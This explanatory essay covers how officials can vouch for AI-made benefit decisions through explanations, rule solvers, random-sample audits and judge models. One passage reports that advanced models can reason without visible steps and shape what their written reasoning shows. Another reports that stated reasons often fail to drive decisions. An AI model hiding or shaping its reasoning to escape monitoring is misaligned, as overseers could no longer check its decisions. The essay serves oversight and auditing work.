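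Two of their requests show why a model's confidence is a poor guide to whether an explanation is faithful. One asked for the time difference between California and New York. The model chose the right category with a probability of 0.997, and almost all of that probability depended on one Portuguese word, "horária". The other asked for notifications about calendar events. The model chose its category with a probability of 0.9999, but no single word changed the decision. A single-word explanation is therefore faithful for the first request but useless for the second, even though the probabilities are nearly identical.

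Explanations also go out of date. Versions 1.13 and 1.14 of the Jev model made the same decision on about 99% of requests, but they must have given different weights to 10% to 13% of the words or phrases in them. An office that keeps an explanation on file should record which version produced it.

As another test, Brom and Weigang suggest sending the model an empty input, which takes a single query. After further training, one version of Laya picked the right option out of five 42% of the time without seeing the request. Before that training, it managed 18%, about what guessing would achieve. It had probably learned which options were common. If the benefits model confidently recommends stopping payment on a blank file, the director should find out why before approving it.

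### Experiments on explanations and decisions

Early studies suggested that explanations help, because people who saw an AI's recommendation and explanation made better decisions than people working alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that in the studies it reviewed, the AI alone would have done better than people using it. In one study of deceptive hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, people with the AI 75%, and the AI alone 87%. The explanations might have helped just by getting people to agree with the AI more often.

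To find out, they chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that people would gain little by blindly agreeing with it. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw the influential words highlighted reached 88%. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either.

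On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to help people when the answer was right and hurt them when it was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could spot the AI's mistakes there without help. Bansal and colleagues also tried arguing for the second-best answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI's doubtful answers less often, but their accuracy did not improve significantly.

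Language models now write fluent explanations instead of highlighting words, but recent experiments have had similar results. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned above a certain amount. Some saw only a prediction from GPT-4o, an older model, while others also saw a written explanation. The explanations made no significant difference to people's accuracy (p = 0.44). People followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutrally worded explanation, and an exploratory analysis suggests that much of the increase was on wrong predictions.

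In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with advice that was right 75% of the time. Explanations raised the share of correct advice that people accepted from 69.9% to 74.6%. But people overrode 37.7% of the wrong advice when it came with an explanation and 40.0% when it did not. By these figures, they were right to accept or override the advice in about 65% of cases with explanations and 62% without, whereas accepting all of it would have been right in 75%.

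Some people also saw two separate assessments, one based on the car's photographs and the other on its specifications. People followed the advice more when the two agreed, although the experimenters had arranged the cases so that agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) gave people an AI's help in stages. Their accuracy was 37.0% on their own and 49.8% once they saw the AI's answer. It was 48.8% once they also saw the AI's explanation, but their confidence still rose.

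Other evidence suggests that explanations can help. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments, and in the one on detecting deceptive text, all three types of explanation reliably improved people's decisions. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. Explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002).

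That analysis cannot show that the explanations caused the gains, since experiments with explanations may differ from the others in many ways. It also compares people using AI with people alone, the comparison that Bansal and colleagues found misleading. In experiments that also tested the AI alone, people using AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations on average.

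An explanation that makes people agree with the AI more often will raise their average accuracy whenever the AI is more accurate than they are. But the benefits office pays caseworkers to find the 300 wrongful stops among 2,000, and agreeing with the AI more often does not help them do that.

### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only if it helps people check the answer. Its main example is a maze. Finding out whether there is a way through may take a long search, but if the AI draws a path, anyone can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. People can then accept the AI's good answers quickly and spend their time on the rest.

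They applied this test to 29 results from earlier studies. In five, the explanation let people check the AI's answer, and in all five people and AI together did better than either alone. Of the 24 where the explanation did not let people check the answer, people and AI together did better than either alone in only three, and in those three they also did so without the explanations.

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results had been published. One of the five studies they count as successes is a trivia study that Bansal and colleagues had listed among those where the AI alone did better. Still, the argument accounts for both the disappointing experiments and the exceptions. Highlighted words in a film review show what influenced the AI, but a reader still has to read the whole review to judge whether it is favourable. If the question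 is where Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace answers it.

For a single decision, Fok and Weld therefore consider fidelity less important than whether someone can check the answer. If the quoted payslip shows that the cleaner is paid fortnightly, the caseworker does not need to know whether the model used that line. Fidelity matters much more to the director who approves the system and needs to know whether it relies on, say, people's postcodes. Fok and Weld mention a lung cancer model that highlights a mark outside the lung, which would be a reason to distrust it even if its diagnosis were correct.

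Quoted evidence could save the benefits office a lot of work. If a caseworker can compare a payslip line with the model's reading in two minutes, checking all 2,000 stops takes 67 hours instead of 1,000. But the quick check covers only what the system quoted. It would miss a letter elsewhere in the file showing that the cleaner lost her job last week.

Quotations also support decisions to stop a benefit better than decisions to continue it. One payslip can show that somebody earns too much, but no single document can show that a person has no other income. Similarly, one blocked path in the maze does not prove that there is no way out.

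### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that text may not show how they reached the decision. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), a study of matching patients to clinical trials, tested whether stated reasons drive decisions. When a system rejected a patient, the researchers edited the patient's record so that the stated reasons no longer applied, then ran the system again. For example, if the stated reason was a poor kidney test, changing the result to normal should have made the patient eligible.

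Systems that relied on a language model alone changed their decision after the edits in only 26.6% to 65.0% of cases, depending on the system and the model. Asking one of them to list every change needed for eligibility raised its rate of changed decisions from 48.9% to 57.7%. A clinician who audited a sample of the edits judged about 80% of them valid, so faulty edits may explain some of the unchanged decisions. Even so, the stated reasons were often incomplete or were not what decided the case.

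This may become harder to detect as models become more capable. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reported that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., 2026), an OpenAI study, found that models' ability to reason without writing the steps down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. The institute still thinks other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning for monitoring models.

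Written reasoning is more useful to a signer for finding errors than for ruling them out. A caseworker who reads "£640 a week" next to a fortnightly payslip has found a mistake, but reasoning that looks sensible is only weak evidence that the decision is correct.

The office also has to decide what happens when a model's reasoning stops before it reaches an answer. In Delaunay's test of filters for malicious requests, one model reached its text limit before answering 63 of 300 requests. The software treated unanswered requests as harmless, but 59 of the 63 were attacks. A benefits system should pass unfinished cases to a caseworker.

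### Decisions derived from rules

The clinical trial study also presents VERDICT, a system whose explanation cannot come apart from its decision in this way, because a separate program derives both from the same rules and facts. It works in five steps:

1. A language model translates the trial's entry rules into precise conditions, such as a diagnosis or a minimum test result.
2. The language model searches the patient's record for each fact. If one is missing, a written policy may supply a default. Otherwise the fact stays unknown. The system labels every value as observed, imputed (supplied by a policy) or unresolved.
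3. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and numerical conditions can all be true together, makes the decision. If some choice of values for the unknown facts satisfies every condition, the patient is eligible, and the system lists those values as assumptions.
4. The solver finds the smallest set of facts that would have to change to reverse the decision.
5. A language model puts the result into plain English.

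In the cleaner's case, suppose the dates on the payslip are illegible. If the office has no policy for this, the solver finds that fortnightly pay would satisfy the income rule, so it recommends continuing the payment and lists "paid fortnightly" as an assumption. If the policy is to treat unclear payslips as weekly, the solver recommends stopping the payment and marks the pay period as imputed. Both derivations are valid, but the outcome depends on the policy for missing facts, which the office has to justify in law.

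Robodebt's averaging was a policy of this kind. A solver would have applied it to every case without error. The records would at least have shown that the fortnightly earnings were imputed, which might have led an official to ask whether the law allowed averaging.

The study tested VERDICT on two sets of synthetic patient records and measured its F1 score, which combines the share of patients it called eligible who were eligible with the share of eligible patients it found. On 552 pairs of patients and trials, using GPT-4.1, VERDICT scored 0.900 and the best competing system scored 0.884. On another 363 pairs, using GPT-5-mini, VERDICT scored 0.828 and the best competitor 0.776. A clinician also compared VERDICT's explanations for 16 cases with those of two other systems. The clinician preferred VERDICT's to the first system's in 13 cases and rated three as ties. Compared with the second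 system, the clinician preferred VERDICT's in 11 cases and the other system's in three, with two ties.

VERDICT also applies policies on missing information consistently once it has the facts and conditions right. Two systems that left the final decision to a language model reached the outcome the policy required in only 71% to 81% of cases, even after the researchers had applied the policy to each condition for them.

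But VERDICT still disagreed with the official answer in 59 of the 363 cases, or 16%. The researchers traced all 59:

| Source of the disagreement | Cases |
|---|---|
| VERDICT filled in missing information differently from the official answer | 31 |
| The official answer used a looser idea of eligibility | 14 |
| The language model mistranslated something | 10 |
| The rule was one that nobody can check from a patient's record | 3 |
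| Part of the trial's rules was missing from the input | 1 |

None of the errors came from a faulty derivation. Some may not be real errors, because the official answers came from a test of search results and did not always follow the strict entry rules. But the 10 mistranslations alone affected 2.8% of all decisions, and the benefits office tolerates errors in only 2% of stops.

### Machine-checked proofs and their limits

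Mathematicians already accept some results without anyone redoing the work. They write the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program checks that every step follows logically from the previous ones. The proof may have taken years to find, or an AI system that nobody fully understands may have found it, but neither affects whether it is valid. A reader has to trust the checking program and confirm that the formal statement means what it should.

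Brom and Weigang used Lean to check part of their work on accepting answers without review. It checked a proof that if the answers in every accepted score band meet an accuracy target, then the accepted answers as a whole meet it too. An officer can rely on that without following the algebra. But somebody still has to examine files to find out whether 98% of the stops in the benefits office's top band are correct, because Lean cannot establish that.

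Lean also checked a second result, about how likely the accepted answers are to meet the target as accuracy changes over time. The proof assumes that accuracy changes in a particular way. If accuracy changes differently in real cases, the proof is still valid, but the officer can no longer rely on its conclusion.

A solver's decision to stop a payment has the same limits. The officer can accept the derivation without repeating it, but needs separate assurance that the formal rules match the law and that the facts match the person's circumstances.

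A lawyer and an experienced caseworker could check the rules by inventing a few dozen cases and agreeing on the answers before running the system. The cases should include incomes one penny above and below the limit, people paid every four weeks, a one-off redundancy payment and files with missing pages. Caseworkers also have to compare the extracted facts with the original documents and look for relevant facts the system left out, because invented cases will not show whether it misreads real payslips. With 20,000 files a month, they can do this only for a sample.

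## Checking a random sample of decisions

A random sample lets the officer put a limit on the error rate of a whole batch, including the files nobody opens, however little anyone understands the model. In the benefits office, the check has six steps:

1. Once the model has finished the month's renewals, the office freezes its recommendations and lists every one of them.
2. The office draws files from the list at random.
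3. Qualified caseworkers decide these cases from the original documents, without seeing what the model recommended.
4. The office compares their decisions with the model's and counts the errors, using the definition in the claim.
5. The office calculates the upper bound, which is the highest error rate still compatible with the sample, here at 95% confidence.
6. The officer signs only if the upper bound is no higher than the tolerable error rate.

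The list comes first because the office cannot draw a file that is missing from it. If the list omits 400 handwritten renewals held in a separate queue, the sample provides no evidence about them. US election officials face the same problem when they check machine counts against paper ballots. They draw the ballots from a manifest, a record of how many ballots each box holds. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026) warns that small errors in the manifest can invalidate the guarantee of the most efficient audit methods.

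Outsiders should be able to verify how the sample was drawn. After the 2022 elections, Pennsylvania officials rolled ten-sided dice to make a random 20-digit number (Walker 2026, *Here's how we know the election results will be accurate*). A published program can turn such a number into a list of ballots to check, and anyone who enters the same number gets the same list. In *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits*, Lindeman and Stark (2012) prefer this method to letting officials choose the ballots or drawing slips of paper, because observers cannot confirm that those two methods are fair.

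The benefits office should draw its random sample after locking the batch of decisions against changes, so that nobody can tidy up the sampled files beforehand. If reviewers cannot find a file, they should count it as an error instead of replacing it with another, since missing papers may be a sign of a bad decision.

### How many files to check

A confidence threshold with a 5% error limit needed at least 59 labelled cases without an error. For any limit p, the same calculation gives

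n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

For a limit of 1%, this gives 298.1, so the office needs 299 files without an error. For a limit of 0.5%, it needs 598. Dividing 3 by the limit gives a good approximation.

The number of decisions that need checking hardly depends on the size of the batch, unless the sample is a large part of it. Lindeman and Stark calculate that officials could have confirmed Barack Obama's 2008 win in California, where he had 61% of the vote, by examining about 97 of 13.7 million ballots.

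If the reviewers find k errors, the upper bound is the value of p that solves

sum for i from 0 to k of C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05.

If a sample contains k errors, the upper bound on the true error rate is the rate at which a sample of that size would have k errors or fewer only 5% of the time. For 299 files, the upper bound is 1.0% with no errors, 1.6% with one, 2.1% with two and 2.6% with three. With three errors, the true rate could easily be 2%, even though the observed rate of 1% seems to meet a 1% limit.

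As with the threshold, the 95% describes the method, not the chance that a batch that passed is within the limit.

A test that allows no errors is cheap but often rejects good systems. If only 0.2% of decisions are wrong, a sample of 299 still contains at least one error 45% of the time. The office can allow some errors if it commits to a larger sample in advance:

| Errors allowed | Files needed for a 1% limit | How often a system with a 0.2% error rate fails |
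|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 45% |
| 1 | 473 | 24% |
| 2 | 628 | 13% |
| 3 | 773 | 7% |

The office's continuations have an error rate of 0.56%, within the 1% limit, but they would fail the zero-error test in about four months out of five. To have a better than 80% chance of passing, the office would need to check about 3,000 files and allow up to 20 errors. That would cost £60,000, as much as the wrongful continuations cost in a month.

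The officer could instead sign two claims about continuations. The first would be that this month's error rate is below 3.3%, the rate at which checking every file would pay for itself. A sample of 299 files with no more than four errors would support this claim, and the present model would pass that test about 97% of the time. The second would be that the error rate over a longer period is below 1%, based on files from that period. This claim would not describe any single month. The officer has to choose this arrangement before seeing any results.

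### Separate samples for stops and continuations

A tenth of the decisions are stops, so a random sample of 299 from the whole batch will contain about 30 of them. Even if all 30 are right, the upper bound on the error rate for stops is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or 9.5%. As many as 190 households could be losing their payments by mistake, although the sample as a whole supports the claim that fewer than 1% of decisions are wrong.

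The office should therefore sample stops and continuations separately, as two strata. To meet their limits, it needs 149 clean stops and 299 clean continuations. The claim also sets a 3% limit for stops in certain groups, such as disabled people, so each group needs 99 clean files. Some of those can come from the 149 if the office drew them at random within the group.

To estimate the error rate for the whole batch, the office has to weight each stratum by its share of the decisions:

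estimated error rate = sum over strata of (share of all decisions × error rate in the stratum's sample).

Suppose reviewers find 23 errors in 150 stops (15.3%) and two in 300 continuations (0.67%). The estimated error rate for the whole batch is 0.1 × 15.3% + 0.9 × 0.67% = 2.1%, close to the true 2%. Dividing 25 errors by 450 files would give 5.6%, which is too high because stops make up a third of the sample but only a tenth of the batch.

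The precision of the estimate depends on how the office divides its files between the strata. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give the variance as

sum over strata of W² × (1 − n/N) × S² / n,

where W is the stratum's share of the batch, N its size, n the number of files drawn from it and S² the variance of right and wrong answers within it. Because W is squared, a small sample from a large stratum does the most damage.

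They tested this on 8,000 multiple-choice answers from the language model GPT-5.5, of which 80.5% were right. They sorted the answers into strata by the model's stated confidence, then simulated 5,000 audits that each checked 200 answers. The typical error of the estimate (root mean square error) was 4.56 percentage points when every stratum got the same number of checks, and 2.46 points when each got checks in proportion to its size. Most answers were in a few strata, so checking every stratum equally wasted checks on the nearly empty ones.

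An ordinary random sample of 200 would have a typical error of about 2.8 points by the standard formula. Compared with that, checking equal numbers of decisions from each stratum was much worse, and checking numbers proportional to each stratum's size was only slightly better. Choi and colleagues also tried the allocation that minimises the variance, which requires knowing in advance how variable each stratum is, but it reduced the error only to 2.41 points.

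The model's confidence scores do not need to be calibrated for this method, because they only sort the answers into strata, and people check a random sample from every stratum.

But proportional allocation is best for estimating a single overall rate, and the benefits officer has a separate limit for stops. A proportional sample of 299 files would again include only 30 stops. The officer should first make sure each stratum has enough files to test it against its own limit, and accept a somewhat less precise overall figure.

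### Stopping early without cheating

A test that allows no errors in 299 files, one in 473 or two in 628 is sound if the office chooses it in advance. But if an officer starts with 299 files and extends the sample each time the model fails, a model with a true error rate of 1% will pass at one of the three stages about 9% of the time, instead of the 5% for a single test. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out that checking an ordinary test after every case, without limit, is certain to produce a false positive eventually.

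Their remedy is to treat the test as a series of bets. An officer could use a simple version for stops, with a limit of 2% and a guess that the improved model's true error rate is about 0.5%. An imaginary gambler starts with £1 and bets that the model is better than the limit. Each correct decision multiplies the money by 0.995/0.98, or 1.015. Each error multiplies it by 0.005/0.02, or 0.25. If exactly 2% of stops are wrong, the bet is fair, since on average the money neither grows nor shrinks:

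0.98 × 1.0153 + 0.02 × 0.25 = 1.

If 2% or more are wrong, the gambler makes no profit on average, and the chance of ever turning £1 into £20 is at most one in 20, however often the office looks at the running total. The officer can therefore accept the claim as soon as the total reaches £20.

With no errors, this test takes 198 files, compared with 149 for the fixed test. Each error adds about 92 files. If the guessed error rate of 0.5% is correct, this test takes about 370 files on average, but the fixed test would reject the same model more than half the time. The office can also give up at any point, for example after 600 files, and have caseworkers decide every stop, without making a false pass more likely.

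The bet would also work for the continuations. If the office used a guess of 0.56% and a limit of 1%, it would need about 2,500 files on average, or eight or nine months of samples at 300 a month.

### Searching for the worst group

Zhou and colleagues use betting mainly for a different kind of audit, in which the auditor looks for a group of cases where the model performs badly. This audit can prove that such a group exists. The auditor chooses each case based on earlier results, so the sample is deliberately unrepresentative and cannot be used to estimate the average error rate. In their simulations, an auditor who already knew where the model was weak often needed only 15 to 25 cases.

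One test of the method used a system that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. People had labelled 81 notes in 28 categories, which allowed 2,268 comparisons. The system agreed with them 88% of the time, above the 83% threshold, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. The automated auditor was not given the categories. It used the text and the results so far to predict which cases were likely to fail, and concentrated on the weaker categories. A random sample could have confirmed that the system was accurate enough on average without revealing these weaknesses.

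When such an audit finds no problems, the result is only as reliable as the auditor. In simulations with science questions, auditors following a fixed plan frequently passed a model that was poor at chemistry. Zhou and colleagues warn against treating a weak auditor's pass as proof that a system works for every group. They show that a pass can eventually justify this conclusion if the auditor has a large enough budget and a strategy that is certain to find a bad group whenever one exists.

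Their tests also counted a group as bad only if it made up at least 5% of cases. Among 2,000 stops, that is 100 people, so such a test is not designed to find a fault affecting 40 people who are paid every four weeks.

The benefits office needs both kinds of check. A random sample supports the error rate in the claim, while an experienced caseworker who suspects problems with, say, redundancy payments should be free to look for them. The office should calculate the upper bound from the random sample alone.

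### How election officials use samples

US certifying officers may rely on samples of small vouchers. Election officials and lawyers also sign off on work they have checked only by sampling.

In a risk-limiting audit, election officials examine randomly drawn paper ballots by hand. They first set a risk limit, the largest chance that the audit will let a wrong result stand. They then keep drawing until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough or they have counted every ballot by hand.

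One version works much like the gambler's bet. Suppose the machines gave the winner 60% of the vote. Officials start with 1 and multiply it by 1.18 for each sampled ballot for the winner and by 0.82 for each other valid ballot. With a risk limit of 10%, they can stop when the result exceeds 9.9. Lindeman and Stark calculate that this takes 120 ballots on average, but 480 if the winner had 55% and 3,860 if the winner had 52%. Close elections need large samples because the winner's share is not far above half, just as the office's continuations need them because their error rate is not far below the limit.

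Another version compares each sampled ballot with the computer's reading of it and usually needs fewer ballots. In a 2011 election in Merced County, California, the margin in the mayoral contest was 2.7% of the 7,120 ballots cast. The auditors first published the computer's readings so that nobody could change them afterwards. Four people then each supplied two digits of the random number used to pick the sample. The auditors drew 198 ballots, found that every hand reading matched the computer's, and stopped.

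Georgia checked far more ballots in November 2026. Officials examined 1,050,204 ballots in 600 batches, covering 20 contests with a 5% risk limit, and 99.98% of the votes they checked matched the reported results (Focal News, *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match*, 2026). The number was large partly because Georgia draws whole batches. According to Lindeman and Stark, 100 randomly chosen ballots can be almost as informative as 100 entire precincts. The benefits office should therefore draw individual files rather than every file that arrived on certain days.

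Georgia law requires the audit before officials certify the result, as Verified Voting explains in *Georgia Audit Laws*. But it is unclear whether a hand count would replace the official result if the two disagreed. Before the benefits office draws any files, it should decide what to do if its decisions to stop payments fail the check. For example, it could keep paying all 2,000 people until caseworkers have decided their cases.

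These audits also depend on trustworthy paper ballots. Lindeman and Stark say that without good evidence that nobody has altered, added or lost ballots, an audit may be "mere theater". They add that voters might not check a machine-printed record. In Georgia, voters make their choices on a device that prints the paper ballot, so a hand count can confirm what the ballots show but not that every voter checked theirs.

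An election audit is also easier in one respect, because a few misread ballots do not change the result if the winner is well ahead, whereas each wrongful stop harms a household even when the batch is within its error limit.

### How lawyers sample discarded documents

In US civil cases, each side has to give the other relevant documents. A lawyer signs to certify, after "a reasonable inquiry", that the disclosure is complete and correct. There may be millions of documents, so software selects the ones that seem relevant and nobody reads most of the rest.

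The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, in *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al.* (2018), considered how a lawyer could justify that signature. The case concerned the price of a drug for infants with a rare seizure disorder, and the two sides had agreed to find documents by searching for keywords. The court observed that any search will miss some relevant documents, and that a random sample of the documents it leaves out can show roughly how many. The drug company objected to the cost of sampling but offered no evidence of it. The court held that sampling was part of a reasonable inquiry, though it did not expect the disclosure to be perfect.

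Lawyers use the term "elusion rate" for the share of discarded documents that are relevant. The plaintiffs proposed a sample with a margin of error of two percentage points at 95% confidence, which requires up to about 2,400 documents. That margin can be far too wide when relevant documents are rare.

A low error rate can still mean many errors when the number of decisions is large. Favro's 2023 order in *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*, a patent dispute over portable fans, gives an example. Favro was the special master the court had appointed to settle disputes over documents. Deal Genius had produced 54 documents, then sampled 2,397 of those it had discarded and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%. Because 662,502 documents had been discarded, that rate implied that about 530 relevant ones remained, roughly ten times as many as the company had produced. The upper bound for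 two errors in 2,397 is 0.26%, or about 1,700 documents.

The other side then proposed one more search, which found 28 documents, all relevant and none in the sample. Favro thought this raised doubts about the sample's reliability and ordered the company to review the results of another search. The order was sensible, but a sound sample of that size would miss all 28 about nine times in ten. It would be a mistake to ignore the number of documents that the low rate represented.

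ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* recommends also sampling the documents reviewers have marked as relevant or irrelevant. The benefits office should likewise sample the stops its caseworkers decide, because people make mistakes too.

Courts have begun to apply these ideas to generative AI. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, decided in July 2026, a California court allowed LinkedIn to use an AI tool to review documents (Baker McKenzie, *Early court approval for AI document review*, 2026). LinkedIn's reviewers had sampled documents from each category the tool used, according to Conventus Law. New York Law Journal's *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (2026) attributes the outcome to this kind of sampling and validation, not to the tool.

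The court refused to make LinkedIn disclose its elusion estimates, partly because the plaintiffs had not identified a specific fault in what LinkedIn produced (Arnold & Porter, *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny*, 2026). The refusal saves time and money, but it makes faults harder for the plaintiffs to find, since an elusion estimate might reveal one. The lawyer who signs doesn't have to identify a fault first and should ask for the estimate.

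### How a sample can mislead

Checking a sample of decisions puts a useful upper limit on the error rate only if the sample was drawn at random. Choi and colleagues show that the checked files establish little by themselves. If 300 renewals chosen for convenience out of 20,000 are all right, the other 19,700 could still all be wrong, so the error rate could be anywhere from zero to 98.5%.

Reviewers' mistakes can distort the result in either direction. If caseworkers notice only 80% of the model's errors, finding none in 299 files supports an upper limit of 1.25% on its error rate instead of 1%, and the office would need to find none in 373 files to support the 1% limit. If caseworkers wrongly mark 1% of correct decisions as errors, a perfect model would fail the 299-file zero-error test 95% of the time.

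A senior colleague can correct the false alarms by reviewing every file on which the caseworker and the model disagree. This does not catch mistakes they both make, so the colleague should also decide a random sample of the files on which they agree. A second model could do some of this checking more cheaply, but the office would have to measure its errors too.

Sampling is also a poor way to control rare but serious errors. Mondaq's *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown* points out, for example, that the elusion rate does not show whether the missing documents are critical to the case. The benefits officer will accept at most four wrongful stops a month to households already behind with their rent. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 stops affect such households. If a random sample of 90 of these contained no errors, the officer could be 95% confident that no more than four of the 200 were wrong. But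 checking the other 110 would cost only £2,200, and the office values a lost home at £10,000, so it should check them all.

For an error that must not happen more than once in 10,000 decisions, the office would need 29,956 clean files, which is more than a month's batch. The office would do better to prevent the error, for instance with a rule that the system cannot stop a payment to someone in hospital without a caseworker's decision.

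Finally, reviewers sometimes cannot determine the right answer. Someone with undeclared cash earnings may have a file that looks in order. If reviewers mark such cases as correct, the sample measures whether the decision fits the file, not whether the person was entitled to the money. Employers and tax records can settle some of these cases.

The office should count unresolved cases separately and calculate the upper bound twice, once assuming they are all correct and once assuming they are all wrong. With no known errors and 12 unresolved cases among 299 continuations, the upper bound is 1% if all 12 are correct and more than 6% if all 12 are wrong. The officer can then claim at most that the evidence on file contradicts fewer than 1% of continuations, not that fewer than 1% are wrong.

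## Using a second model to check the first

At £20 a file, checking all 20,000 renewals by hand would cost the benefits office £400,000 a month. A second model, called a judge model, could mark each of the first model's decisions right or wrong overnight, for pennies a file. Because the judge marks every decision, its count of wrong ones has no sampling error, whereas a human check of 300 files can easily be out by a percentage point or more. But the judge also makes mistakes, so the officer has to correct the count for them.

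### Correcting the judge's count

Two numbers describe how a judge errs. Its sensitivity, s, is the share of right decisions that it accepts. Its false-positive rate, α, is the share of wrong decisions that it also accepts. If a share θ of the model's decisions are right, the judge accepts a share

q = s × θ + α × (1 − θ),

and solving for θ gives

θ = (q − α) / (s − α).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traces this correction to a 1978 method for using an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is.

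Suppose the judge accepts 97.4% of the month's decisions and rejects the other 520. At face value, the error rate is 2.6%. If the judge's sensitivity is 0.98 and its false-positive rate is 0.40, then θ = 0.574 / 0.58, or 99.0%, and the error rate is about 1.0%. But if the sensitivity is 0.985, θ = 0.574 / 0.585, and the error rate is about 1.9%. Raising the sensitivity by half a percentage point nearly doubles the estimated error rate because almost all the decisions are right, so the judge would be expected to reject about 100 fewer right decisions. The false-positive rate matters much less here. Raising it from 0.40 to 0.50 moves the first estimate only from 1.0% to 1.3%.

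To know the sensitivity to within half a point, caseworkers would have to check about 3,000 correct decisions, and the error rate would still be uncertain by more than 0.8 points either way. If they instead counted the errors in 3,000 random files, they would know the error rate to within about half a point without using a judge.

The office also can't use these numbers if the supplier measured them on another model. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two models on biology questions, one 4.8 points more accurate than the other. When Fiedler corrected one judge's marks using the same sensitivity and false-positive rate for both models, the better model appeared 33 points worse. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) likewise concludes that users must measure the judge again whenever the first model changes.

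### Why an accurate judge may save no work

Choi and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected estimate as

[q(1 − q)/M + θ²s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − θ)²α(1 − α)/n₀] / (s − α)²,

where M is the number of decisions the judge marks, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of right and wrong decisions that people checked in order to measure the judge. More judging shrinks only the first term. If the judge accepts many wrong answers, s − α is small and all three terms grow.

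Researchers tested eight models on each of two benchmarks and had the other seven judge each model's answers, which made 56 pairs per benchmark. For each pair, they calculated whether measuring the judge would take fewer human labels than checking a random sample of answers directly, for the same precision. It took fewer for only six pairs on the 8,000 text questions and for none on the 1,000 questions with images.

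Even this comparison favours the judge, because it treats judging as free and unlimited and leaves out the work of finding enough wrong answers to measure the false-positive rate. In the benefits office, where 2% of decisions are wrong, caseworkers would have to check about 5,000 files to find 100 wrong decisions. When Choi and colleagues added the cost of running the judge, the best of the six pairs saved money if a human label cost more than about $0.09, but the worst saved money only if a label cost more than $21.55.

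A judge model's overall accuracy is a poor guide to its value. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but using it would take four times as many human labels as direct sampling. A judge that accepted every answer would have been 80.5% accurate, because GPT-5.5 got 80.5% of the questions right. When GPT-5.5 judged the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, it was 89% accurate and cut the human labels needed by about 30%.

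The benefits judge has the same weakness. The month's 400 errors and 520 rejections fit a false-positive rate of about 1.4%, with the judge rejecting 240 wrong decisions and 280 right ones. Its marks are correct 97.8% of the time, slightly less often than if it had accepted every decision. An officer should therefore ask a supplier for the sensitivity and the false-positive rate instead of the accuracy.

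### Combining human checks with the judge's marks

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed a method that uses a model's marks to refine a human count. People check a random sample and the judge marks the whole batch. The estimate is then

error rate = h + λ × (J − j),

where h is the share of the sample that people found wrong, j is the share of the sample that the judge rejected, J is the share of the whole batch that it rejected, and λ is a weight.

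Suppose caseworkers check 300 files and find six wrong, or 2.0%. The judge rejected nine of the 300 (3.0%) but only 2.6% of the batch. The sample therefore probably contains a slightly higher share of bad decisions than the batch, so the estimate should come down. With a weight of 0.45, it becomes 2.0% + 0.45 × (2.6% − 3.0%), or 1.8%. A judge that is too harsh or too lenient does not systematically skew the estimate, because its bias affects both rejection rates equally and cancels out.

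Chen and colleagues proved that in large samples this method is more precise than correcting for sensitivity and false positives. But the original version sets the judge's weight, λ, to 1, and *PPI++* (2023) points out that poor predictions then make the result less precise than the human labels alone. *PPI++* therefore sets the weight from the data, lowering it to zero if the judge is useless. With the benefits judge, a weight of 1 would require about 14% more human checks than using no judge. At the best weight, about 0.45, checking 300 files would be as precise as checking 400 without the judge. That would save £2,000 a month, less the cost of the judge.

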